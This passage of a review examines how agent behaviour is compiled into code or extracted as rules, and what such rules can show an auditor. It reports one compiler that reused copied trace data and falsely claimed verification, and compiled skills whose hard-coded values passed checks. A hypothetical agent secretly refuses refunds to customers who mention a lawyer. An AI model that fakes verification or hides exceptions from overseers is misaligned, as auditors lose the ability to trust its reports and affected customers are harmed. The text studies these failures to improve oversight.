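| Loose (α = 0.1) | General model | 272 | 48.9% |
| Stricter (α = 0.4) | General model | 194 | 28.4% |
| Stricter (α = 0.4) | The original agent | 253 | 53.8% |

With the loose guard, 133 of the system's 272 compiled answers were wrong, and it labelled security problems as ordinary bugs 32 times. It still seemed to be working, because it answered most tickets at almost no cost and raised no errors. The stricter guard reduced these mistakes. But the general model, which had a different prompt from the agent, gave labels outside the allowed list, so AUTO rejected three attempts to update the program.

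The researchers recommend the configuration in the last row. It was the cheapest of the three, AUTO accepted every update, and the compiled answers matched the agent's on 96.9% of previously recorded inputs. Yet more than half of the compiled answers differed from the intended labels, because the agent had only three labels for a stream with six. A guard of this kind can't fix that, because it compares requests with earlier requests and never checks whether an answer is right. The label mismatch also means that the loose guard may not have caused all of the 48.9%.

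Other compilers use different guards. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read a short description of the compiled procedure and decide whether the procedure fits the request. If a program then crashes twice, runs out of time or leaves out a required output, the model takes over that one step and the rest stays compiled. This happened in 11 of 481 runs. The model does not take over when a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer.

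El Yadouni and Li specify a guard that sends a request to a compiled workflow only if the request is similar enough to earlier ones. They didn't measure the guard's accuracy, although their workflow ends by requesting money.

### Which steps become code

García-Carrasco and colleagues sort the steps of a workflow by what they can produce. Code handles every step that calls a tool or calculates something. A model handles bounded decisions by choosing from a list of options or giving a score. If its answer isn't among the options, the workflow stops with an error. The model can write freely only in open-ended steps, such as drafting a message. Free text cannot determine which step comes next, so a reader can see every possible path before the workflow runs.

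The researchers compiled three AppWorld tasks, and the wording of the request largely determined what became code. The first task was to remove all songs released before or after a certain year. All 13 steps became code because the program could read the year and the word "before" directly from the request. The second was to follow all artists in a genre with at least a certain number of followers. Its workflow had 20 steps, including one in which a model matched the request to a genre in the app. The third was to move an alarm and switch off the others. It needed a model to make two decisions, which alarm the user meant and whether to move it earlier or later.

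The compiled workflows solved all 30 held-out cases, and the original agent solved 29. By the 3/n rule, 30 successes out of 30 are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%. The held-out cases had new users, dates and data, but every instruction had already appeared in the traces. The test therefore shows little about how the workflows handle requests that are phrased differently.

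The researchers compiled each task three times from the same traces and got different workflows. The three for the artist task had 20, 15 and 19 steps. Two of the three song workflows used a model to interpret the comparison with the year, while the other did it in code. Each of the nine workflows solved all ten held-out cases for its task, but they could still differ on a request whose wording none of the traces contained, so an auditor's approval of one workflow does not extend to the next compilation.

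When compiled from only one trace, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 cases and the song workflow 2 of 10, because the compiler treated details of the one recorded request as part of the procedure. With three traces, both solved all ten. The artist workflow needed only one trace.

### What a replay can miss

A replay is a useful test only if the program has to do the work again. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler copied the artists from the traces into its own program, ran the workflow on this copy, and reported that it had verified the result. The researchers then added a rule that every value must come from the real system. Another early workflow made all the right changes but did not signal to the benchmark that it had finished, so the task counted as incomplete.

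Ni and colleagues watch an agent use a written skill once, then compile the skill into a mix of programs and plain-language steps for the model. Before accepting the result, they check that the parts fit together, that each program builds, and that the whole procedure runs again in a fresh copy of the task. But this rerun uses the values from the original request, so a program with those values hard-coded can pass. Three compiled skills had hard-coded values and gave wrong answers when the researchers changed the request.

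Their compiled skills generally handled changed inputs well. The researchers altered the inputs of 23 requests so that the original answer would be wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score was 0.83 with the compiled skill and 0.81 without it. However, they built these tests from tasks that the agent had solved. On the full set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's average score was only about 0.54 with or without compilation. The compiler has no information about whether the run it copies succeeded, so it can also turn a failed run into a program.

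Watching one run is still much better than watching none. When the researchers compiled skills from only the written procedure and the request, the model had to guess details such as file locations and formats. A program failed visibly in 32 of the 84 tasks. In 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and 9 of those tasks scored zero.

A stricter test is to change what happens and check whether the rules still hold. In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) test rules that predict events in video games this way. They return the game to a saved position, try a different series of actions, and compare the outcome with the prediction. Rules that fit the recorded games can still fail this test. A shop could run the same test on a simulated refund desk, but could hardly run it with real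 customers' money.

### Compiling instructions instead of traces

If a procedure is already written down, a compiler can start from the text. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills in areas such as data protection and financial regulation. One skill, for health records in the United States, requires an agent to check that a company has signed a certain agreement before sending it patient data. A model still judges whether a text contains patient data, but the compiled program ensures that the check happens and blocks the transfer if there is no agreement.

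A language model extracts the requirements from the text, notes the passage each one comes from, and arranges them in a typed plan. A second pass looks for omissions. After further checks, a fixed procedure turns the plan into code without calling a model.

This approach helps an overseer because it takes the written procedure as the standard, not an agent's habits. If the refund shop compiled its terms this way, the program would not contain the exception for customers who mention a lawyer. Compiling the rules also addresses the problem that models often ignore advisory rules. When four models read the skills as text, they followed between 26.2% and 54.0% of the applicable requirements on average. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four reached 100%, and with two other compilers they reached at least 96.4%.

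The 100% figure shows only that the required steps took place in the right order. A model that wrongly decides that a text contains no patient data can still satisfy the requirement to make that decision. The judge was another language model, GPT-5, which saw the program's structure as well as the record of each run. Even Opus built only 83.7% of the mandatory requirements into the program's structure, leaving the rest as instructions that a model had to follow. GPT-5.6-Sol built in 72.3% and left out 2.5% altogether.

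SIGIL's checks can show that a plan is consistent but can't prove that the compiler interpreted the text correctly, as Dantanarayana and colleagues acknowledge. If the shop's terms specify "within 30 days" and the compiler counts from the order instead of the delivery, the program will enforce the wrong deadline every time.

### Programs that come with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*. They propose that powerful AI systems run only as code with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, on hardware that checks the proof first. Neural networks would still do the learning, because adjusting weights step by step is far easier than searching through all possible programs. But once a network has learned an algorithm, they argue, ordinary code can execute it just as efficiently. An AI could write both the code and the proof, and people would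 only have to trust the proof checker, which can be very short (one existing checker has 300 lines of Python).

They call this the only path to guaranteed control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary might find it. This reasoning is valid for an exact model of the computer. But a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so not having found one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

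A proof also covers only the requirements in its specification. A specification is easy to write for the refund program, but nobody knows how to write one for "do no harm to people". Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with help from AI, and suggest starting with clearer goals, such as making it impossible to access a computer without valid credentials.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2024) presents a small-scale test of the extraction step using MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it does. Next, it examines the network's internal states. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, enough to store exactly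 two bits. MIPS replaces the clusters with bits, records how each combination of bits leads to the next, and searches for the shortest formulas that fit.

For binary addition, the resulting program does the following, in slightly simplified form:

```
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(first, second):
    digit = carry ^ c ^ d
    carry = (carry + c + d) > 1
    output.append(digit)
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The program adds the way children learn to at school, carrying from one column to the next. The researchers then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far longer than those in the tests. They had to do part of this work by hand.

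MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks on lists of numbers or bits. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The researchers had left out tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, but extraction still failed on about half of the rest. Sometimes noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table of states, so no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't divide into clusters.

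A later paper, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), translates small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to mirror how transformers compute. The full translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the researchers remove every part that has little effect on the output. They often found a short program, such as one that counts brackets, for models that could handle longer inputs than those in their training, but the method failed for models that couldn't. They accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. A match this close is reasonable evidence about how the model works, but a proof about the program would not carry over to the model.

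*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the network to make extraction easier. Ordinary transformers store many features in overlapping patterns of numbers. In the new design, each variable has its own place, one kind of component only fetches values, and another calculates from two values at a time. The method does about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share and can also handle continuous quantities, but it can't be applied to an existing model.

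Another approach is to attach evidence to individual parts of a network. *BlockCert* (2025) describes certificates that a simple program can check, each covering a mechanism extracted from a single block of a transformer. But according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that prove properties of networks still work only on small models. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but a proof needs a program and a specification to start from, and researchers have neither for an agent that reads customers' emails.

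### What stays opaque

In a compiled workflow, a reader can see where a model still decides and often which options it has, but not why it picks one. The number of such steps is a poor measure of their importance. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' artist workflow, 19 of 20 steps are code, but in the remaining step a model picks the genre, which determines every artist the workflow follows. In the Venmo task, the decision left to the model determines who receives a request for money. El Yadouni and Li's compiler is supposed to refer the decision to a person when it can't classify the origin of a value in an irreversible action. It classified this value as a decision for a model, so its rules require no human approval, although the researchers recommend approval for irreversible actions.

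The compiler is usually a language model too, so nobody can fully trace why it wrote a particular line. El Yadouni and Li didn't record which model they used, but they keep a note for each dependency, with its value, the call it came from and the alternatives the compiler ruled out. SIGIL's links from requirements to passages serve a similar purpose. A reviewer can check these notes and links without trusting the compiler, but they don't show what the compiler overlooked.

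Suppose a compiler receives the traces of the refund agent that refuses customers who mention a lawyer. If it writes this exception into the program, the shop can read the line and delete it. But if it leaves "is this request acceptable?" as a residual decision for a model to make, the refusals may well continue, even though almost every other step in the workflow is readable.

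## When a rule set costs more than it saves

Every compiled rule can save the refund shop some calls to a model, but the program also has to test the rule on the many requests where it doesn't apply. Even a rule that is always right can therefore slow the system down. Researchers discovered this in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a program that searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal.

At each point in its search, PRODIGY chooses a goal to work on, an action to try and the objects to use. It learns control rules for these choices by explanation-based learning, such as a rule that rejects an action bound to fail. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) warned in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that the benefits of such rules must outweigh the computation needed to test whether they apply. According to Francis and Ram (1994) in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based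 Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, PRODIGY could get slower after learning, which became known as the utility problem.

### Minton's formula

Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, had PRODIGY estimate the costs and benefits of each rule it learned. The utility of a rule is

utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average matching cost.

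The savings are the search time the rule avoids when it applies. The frequency is the share of tests in which it applies, and the matching cost is the average time a test takes.

Suppose the shop learns a correct rule for orders in which every item arrived broken. To test the rule, the program looks up each item in a list of damage reports, which takes 2 milliseconds. The rule saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, but it applies to only 1% of requests. Its utility is 100 × 0.01 − 2 = −1 millisecond per request. Over 10,000 requests, the rule saves 10 seconds, but testing it takes 20 seconds. It would break even if it applied to 2% of requests.

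The operationality criterion in Mitchell and colleagues' cup learner allowed any rule written in terms of handles and flat bottoms, however long the rule took to match. Zito-Wolf (1991) explains in a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* that Minton replaced this criterion with measured utility.

In Minton's experiments, PRODIGY solved several hundred randomly generated problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It learned rules from training problems, tested them on further problems, and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved. It typically kept about 20% of the rules. With these, PRODIGY was two to three times as fast as without learning, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules.

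These domains were simple, and Minton arranged the training problems from easy to hard because PRODIGY learned better rules from easy ones. Zito-Wolf also points out that useless rules can distort the measurements. PRODIGY credits them with some of the savings that a good rule would have produced alone, so it may rate the good rule too low.

A rule's utility therefore depends on the planner that receives it, which is how *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) defines utility. If the shop has two correct rules that both reject late requests, either may be worth adding to the program, but once the program has one, the other only slows it down.

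### How a growing library swamps its savings

Francis and Ram work out when the total cost of control rules exceeds their savings. Let C be the number of situations the program examines without control rules and C′ the number it examines with them. Let r be the cost of finding the possible actions in one situation, and m the cost of testing all the control rules there. Learning slows the program down if

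(C − C′) × r < C′ × m.

Suppose that learned rules reduce the search from 1,000 situations to 100, that r is 1 unit, and that each rule takes 0.05 units to test in each situation. The smaller search saves 900 units. With 180 rules, testing also takes 900 units, so the rules save nothing overall. With 300 rules, the program needs 1,600 units for a problem that took 1,000 without them. Even if the rules led straight to the goal in ten steps, they would save nothing once there were 1,980 of them.

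A program that looks up one old solution per problem and adapts it searches its memory only once. With the same savings and the same amount of search work per stored item, it could hold 18,000 solutions before searching took more work than it saved. Many language-model agents also retrieve skills once per task, so they may also be able to store many skills before this happens.

Both calculations assume that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of items, but better matching algorithms can avoid that growth. Kim and Rosenbloom cite experiments in which Soar learned over a million rules and could still use them efficiently.

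### When explanations produce useful rules

The formula also penalises rules that are too narrow. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, by Etzioni and Minton, reports that explanation-based learners often keep irrelevant features of the training example in their rules. Such a rule never gives a wrong answer, but it rarely applies, and the program still has to test whether it does.

*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) attributes PRODIGY's success to explanations that are not recursive, meaning that they don't apply the same piece of reasoning within itself. Explaining how a robot uncovers the block at the bottom of a tower, for example, is recursive, because the learner has to repeat the same argument for each block above it. A rule learned from a tower of four covers only towers of four, so a tower of five needs another, longer rule. The explanation of why a robot can't pick up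 a block while holding another is not recursive, and its length is the same for every tower.

Zito-Wolf reports from Etzioni's work that explanations of success, unlike explanations of failure, tend to be recursive. This would explain why most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other.

Etzioni also tested whether PRODIGY needed solved examples at all. His program STATIC derives control rules from the definition of the problem space alone, and it matched PRODIGY's learner in each of Minton's domains. It produced its rules 26 to 77 times faster and sped PRODIGY up by up to three times as much as learning from examples did (*STATIC*, Etzioni, 1991). At least in these small domains, STATIC avoided the problem that Mitchell and colleagues had expected of a learner without examples, which was wasting most of its effort on rules nobody needs.

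### Expensive chunks

Just a few rules can slow Soar down. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured eight tasks before and after chunking.

| Task | Chunks learned | Actions fell by a factor of | Match time per action rose by a factor of | Total match time (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 7 | 1.01 |
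| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 | 17 | 3.1 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task, but in the first four tasks, each action took so much longer that the total match time rose. In the magic square task, five chunks made Soar four times slower. Of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history, only these four had this problem.

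The grid task shows how one rule can become so expensive. The agent has to find a path between two points, and each inner point has four neighbours. Suppose a chunk recognises that a goal is ten steps away. Its conditions are that the current point has some neighbour, that this neighbour has a neighbour, and so on up to the goal. Soar's matcher looks for every possible way to satisfy the conditions and can't use any hints about which direction is promising. It finds 4 candidates for the first step, 16 for the first two and 64 for the first three. For ten steps, it builds about 1.4 million partial matches. In general, if each of D conditions can match in B ways, the number is

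B + B² + … + B^D,

which grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

A long rule can still be quick to match. The chunks in the slow tasks averaged 23.2 conditions, against 18.2 in the fast ones. The slow tasks differed mainly in using more attributes with several values, such as the four neighbours of a point. When every attribute has a single value, B is 1, and a rule with ten conditions needs at most ten partial matches.

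Tambe and colleagues therefore restricted the rule language so that programmers could no longer represent tasks in the ways that make chunks slow to match. The work of matching a chunk then grows at most linearly. They had also considered putting the conditions in the best order, which removed half to three quarters of the matching work in the slow tasks. But finding that order took up to an hour for one rule, and the work still grew exponentially in the worst case. They had considered parallel hardware too, but an exponential search can outgrow any machine.

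The restriction makes rules less general. In the grid, a programmer could replace "neighbour" with four attributes, "north", "east", "south" and "west", each with one value. The rule "the goal is two steps away" then becomes 16 rules, one for each pair of directions. Each rule takes little computation, but the agent has to learn them separately. Kim and Rosenbloom likewise object that tasks may need many more rules and that the learned rules may be very specific. The restriction also limits only how much computation a chunk takes, so a chunk within the limit can still be useless.

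### Search that the agent never had to do

Kim and Rosenbloom looked for a remedy that would keep the full rule language. They compared the search Soar does when it matches a chunk with the reasoning that produced the chunk. An agent on the grid may have preferences that lead it almost straight to the goal. If the chunk leaves these preferences out, the matcher has to try every direction, which the agent never did. Leaving them out can therefore make a chunk slow as well as overgeneral.

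In 1993, Kim and Rosenbloom added the rules behind the preferences to the explanation, which made the match follow the path the agent had taken. In 1996, they found that a chunk could still take more computation than the original reasoning, because Soar flattened the explanation into one list of conditions. Suppose one part of the reasoning finds ten candidate items and an independent part finds ten candidate warehouses. The two parts produce 20 partial matches if they are kept separate, but if they are flattened into one list, the matcher may combine every item with every warehouse and produce 100.

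They therefore changed the matcher so that it kept the structure of the explanation. In the magic square task, Soar took an average of 4.51 seconds per subproblem without learning and 0.50 seconds with the new kind of rule. With flattened rules, Soar never finished learning from the first subproblem, because one rule produced over eight million partial matches and the computer ran out of memory. This large difference comes from a puzzle already known to cause trouble.

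### Does the problem return in language-model agents?

A language model doesn't match conditions this way, so a long skill won't cause an exponential search. But the agent still has to find the right skill in a growing library, the skill takes up space in the prompt, and the model may choose the wrong skill or apply one incorrectly, as in the skill imitation trap.

In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026) ran into the retrieval problem early. They wanted teachers to be able to inspect and edit a problem solver's knowledge. In their system, a small model answers biology questions using a knowledge base. Each entry has a fact or hint and a description of when to use it. At each step, the program retrieves the entry whose description best resembles the model's current goal and notes. When the small model fails, a larger model reviews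 the record and adds entries, and the small model tries again.

The agent solved 27 problems this way, in an average of 3.1 rounds each, and accumulated 188 entries. It had not solved the 28th after 150 rounds, and the researchers stopped the experiment. They attribute the failure to retrieval, because the agent increasingly failed to retrieve new entries as the knowledge base grew. People show a similar pattern, called the fan effect, in which facts that share the same cues become harder to recall.

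In Minton's work on PRODIGY, useless rules wasted time, but here a correct and relevant entry could have no effect because older entries with similar descriptions came up first. Adding more entries, the only repair the larger model could make, may have made this worse. But this was a single run with small models, and the 28th problem may simply have been harder. Trying that problem with an empty knowledge base would help separate the two explanations. Some of the 27 successes are also doubtful evidence of learning, since the larger model sometimes just stored the answer.

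Stronger models cope much better with a crowded library. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, pools of 5 to 100 skills. Each pool contained the skills the benchmark lists as right for the task, plus distractors. As the pools grew from 5 to 100 skills, the listed skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used. The agents still solved 36.4% of tasks with the smallest pools and 39.3% with the largest.

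The number of wrong selections is a poor measure of harm, because the agents opened many skills, often including a right one, and related skills could also help. But the success rate doesn't include the extra tokens and time an agent uses to read many irrelevant skills, which Minton's calculation would subtract from the benefit.

Similarity between skills reduced selection accuracy more than the number of skills did. When the models only had to pick useful skills, without doing the task, 78.9% of their picks were right from a pool of five dissimilar skills and 77.8% from a pool of a hundred. When the other skills resembled the right one, the figures were 53.1% and 43.7%. A shop with ten nearly identical refund procedures may therefore have more trouble choosing the right one than a shop with a hundred procedures for different jobs.

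In the same study, one form of stored experience seems to have hurt agents more than it helped them. Agents solved 59.1% of tasks without stored experience, 55.9% with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and 61.9% with skills distilled from the same runs. The records contained useful commands, but also failed attempts and long explorations, and agents that received them ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, against 1.7% without them. Skills avoided much of this harm, though agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs.

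### Compressing a library

If many skills overlap, a library can store the shared parts once. *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one skill for cleaning a spreadsheet and another for making a pivot table. Both skills load the file, tidy the column names and check the number of rows, so an agent that retrieves both reads these steps twice.

SkillZip divides each skill into sections, such as inputs, operations and checks, and records which sections depend on which. When the same group of sections appears in several skills, it replaces the group with a short reference that the agent can expand. It makes the replacement only if the inputs and outputs match, no dependency is lost, and every operation that changes something still leads to a check. At run time, the agent receives only the sections it needs.

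An experiment on the benchmark SkillsBench compares this with shortening the text.

| Version of the skills | Tokens in the prompt | Dependencies kept | Operations that still lead to a check | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed sections | 6,716 | 100% | 100% | 31.0 |
| Shortened text | 1,941 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 25.5 |
| SkillZip | 1,941 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 33.3 |

Both methods saved the same number of tokens, but shortening the text lowered the score. Shortening a refund procedure, for example, could remove the requirement that the eligibility check come before the payment. The procedure would still read well, but the agent might pay the refund before checking eligibility.

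Retrieval can also do worse than loading everything. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, an agent that received the full skills scored 17.2 on SkillsBench, while one that retrieved whole skills by text similarity scored 10.4. SkillZip's retrieval did better in large libraries. With 100,000 skills, retrieval and preparation took only about a quarter of a second, but the right skill came first in only 65.1% of cases, so the agent still can't rely on the first result.

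### Choosing rules by description length

A system can delete rules that contribute too little instead of compressing them. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for advisory rules about using tools. A language model compares a failed run with a correct one and proposes an if-then rule. The system keeps the rule if it helps on the same task, then translates it into a fixed format so that differences in wording don't affect its length.

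The next step uses the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the least space to write down, counting both the rules and the cases they fail to account for. If the rules correct k out of n earlier failures, their total cost is

α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)],

where α sets the price of length. The system repeatedly removes a rule, or replaces the name of a tool with a category of tools, as long as this lowers the total.

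Suppose that a set of rules corrects 90 of 100 failures, and that without one particular rule it would correct only 85. Removing that rule raises the second part of the cost by 9.8, from 32.5 to 42.3. If the rule is six symbols long, removing it saves 6 when α is 1, which is too little to justify removing it, but 12 when α is 2, which is enough.

The formula has a flaw, which Gao and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its second part is zero both when the rules correct every failure and when they correct none. If a set corrects 40 of 100 failures, removing a rule responsible for five of those corrections lowers both parts of the formula, so the removal counts as an improvement. The method therefore works as intended only while the rules correct more than half of the failures, and Gao and colleagues rely on starting with a set that performs well.

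In their tests, deletion reduced one set from 72 to 67 rules and another from 151 to 121. The accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.2, rose from 27.6% to 31.1% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 56.6% on the other. When a language model merged the rules instead, accuracy was 27.5% and 52.1%. On tasks with new tools, deletion raised accuracy by about one point, which is within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues also retrieve only the relevant rules for each task, because they consider it inefficient and noisy to put every rule in the prompt.

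A third experiment suggests that a few rules learned from a small set of tasks may be enough to improve accuracy. Four rules, learned from 90 training tasks, raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.1% on similar tasks and from 46.0% to 60.0% on tasks with new tools.

### The cost of reading

An overseer has to read the rules, and the rules that need the least computation are often not the easiest to read. Kim and Rosenbloom concede that their faster rules are hard to understand because parts of the conditions are nested and shared. The restricted language of Tambe and colleagues keeps each rule simple, but the overseer may have to read 16 rules instead of one.

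The most obvious drawback of a long rule set is the time it takes to read. At ten seconds per rule, the exact list of 12,802 rules that Lal and Mithal extracted from their income network would take over 35 hours. The shortened list of 553 rules, which loses little fidelity, would take about an hour and a half.

Overlap between rules can increase a reader's work much faster than the length of the rule set does. If any two rules may apply to the same request and recommend different actions, a careful reader has to compare every pair. Deleting a fifth of the rules in RIMRULE's larger set cut the number of pairs by over a third, from 11,325 to 7,260. A fixed order settles the conflicts, but the reader still has to check that none of the first 39 rules applies before using the fortieth. Exceptions stored elsewhere, like Soar's corrective chunks, add even more work.

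The user study by Gajcin and colleagues doesn't show how much these problems reduce people's understanding, because it compared two methods and didn't vary the length of one set of rules. A better test would give people short and long versions of the same set, then measure how well they predict the agent's behavior and how many planted errors they find. The two results could differ, because a short version might make ordinary cases easier to predict while hiding the exceptions that an auditor most needs to find.

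The constructed refund shop shows the trade-off between size and fidelity. The table uses the version with 100 ineligible requests among 10,000.

| Rules | Conditions | Fidelity | Refusals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 98.5% | 0 of 150 |
| Approve if under 100 euros and within 30 days | 2 | 99.5% | 100 of 150 |
| The same, unless the customer mentions a lawyer | 3 | 100% | 150 of 150 |
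| The two conditions, plus a list of the fifty refused order numbers | 52 | 100% | 150 of 150 |

The third condition is worth reading. Listing the fifty order numbers instead would give the same fidelity on these records, but it would not help predict the agent's decision about the next customer who mentions a lawyer.

A penalty on length would rightly rank the third set above the fourth, but it could also remove the exception if the analyst has too few records. Suppose the analyst applies the description-length formula to matches with the agent and adds 10 to the total for each condition. With all 10,000 records, the exception reduces the total for mismatches by 315, so it stays. In a sample of 200 records with one such refusal, the reduction is only 6.3, so the formula removes the exception. The formula counts that refusal as one mismatch among 200, however much it costs the customer.

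## What extracted rules can and cannot show an overseer

With only 200 records and a penalty on length, the analyst at the hypothetical refund shop gets the two-condition rule that doesn't mention lawyers. Suppose an auditor receives this rule with a high fidelity score, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the agent. The auditor is reasoning that the rule matches the agent and is safe, so the agent is safe.

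### The guarantee that carries over

This conclusion is too strong, but a weaker one does follow. Take any requirement that depends only on the case and the decision, for example that eligible customers who mention a lawyer get their refund. Whenever the agent violates the requirement, either the rules give the same decision and violate it too, or the rules disagree with the agent. For cases from a single distribution, therefore,

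agent's violation rate ≤ rules' violation rate + disagreement rate,

where the disagreement rate is 1 minus the fidelity.

On the shop's 10,000 records, the analyst's rule never violates the requirement and disagrees with the agent in 0.5% of cases. The agent's violation rate is therefore at most 0.5%. These two rates alone don't give a lower bound, but every disagreement here is a violation, so the agent's actual violation rate is exactly 0.5%.

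This bound may be enough for a shop that tolerates wrong refusals in 2% of cases, but it is not useful for customers who mention a lawyer. If the overall disagreement rate is d, the rate within a group that makes up a share g of cases can be as high as d/g. Eligible customers who mention a lawyer make up 0.5% of cases, so the bound for them is 100%. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, it would be 10%. If an agent takes many steps, the analyst also has to count violations and disagreements per run.

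The rules also add little to the guarantee, because someone has to run the agent on a sample of cases to estimate the disagreement rate, and could check the same decisions for violations directly. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 cases without a violation put the violation rate below about 0.3%. If the agent and the rules agree on all 1,000 cases and the rules are provably safe, the bound is the same. The rules help mainly when a person would have to judge whether each decision is a violation, because a program can compare the agent's decisions with those of the rules. They also help when a new requirement comes up after the test, because the auditor can check the rules against it without running the agent again.

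Extracted rules can't show that a model meets a requirement about reasons, such as that it must not use race, because rules can match the model's decisions without matching the reasons for them. Many rule sets also fit a model closely, so a company can choose one that makes its model look fair.

### When the cases change

The bound holds only for the distribution on which the analyst measured the disagreement. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens outside that distribution in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with up to ten levels of nesting. They simplified the part of each trained network that selects which earlier bracket to use, for example by reducing its internal vectors to a few dimensions.

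Four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to match the original's predictions nearly every time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the model. A different simplification, which let the network look at only one earlier bracket, matched the original except on strings with deeper nesting than in training. On those strings it did slightly better than the original, so an overseer who relied on it would have expected too much of the model.

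The researchers found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code, whose simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In one model, simplifying a single component lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no such gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make a simplification fail. The gap may arise because a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the sample and loses weaker ones that may matter more elsewhere, much as the shop's analyst loses the exception for lawyers.

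Ordinary surrogates have the same weakness. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network trained on Californian housing data, using only the middle 80% of incomes. For homes in the lowest-income tenth, the surrogate's fidelity fell to 0.289, where 1 is a perfect match.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) that the problem can arise even without simplification. They trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also correctly nested, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. On strings like ")(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.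 The number of layers, a training setting and the random seed all influenced which rule a model followed.

Both rules would therefore have almost perfect fidelity to all 270 models on familiar strings. A few models classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have relied on this strategy for the familiar data, where it would have misclassified half of the unbalanced strings. The researchers suspect that the strategy is left over from early training and that the finished model suppresses it only on familiar inputs.

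Internal evidence helped predict which rule a model would follow: if certain components tracked nesting on familiar strings, the model usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones too. But when Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of these components followed the nesting rule more closely, so the patterns helped predict the rule but did not cause it. Disabling them lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. An intervention test can therefore make a component seem unimportant even though it matters a great deal under other conditions.

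*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports related problems in models with up to eight billion parameters. The paper studies circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to account for its behaviour on a task. A circuit's faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a baseline. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must name the object in a given box. A circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

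The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit can also score high even when the model uses two mechanisms. A circuit found with a mixture of additions and box questions scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions, but a circuit found with additions alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. So even a faithful description of "how the agent handles refunds" could combine several procedures that the agent uses for different customers.

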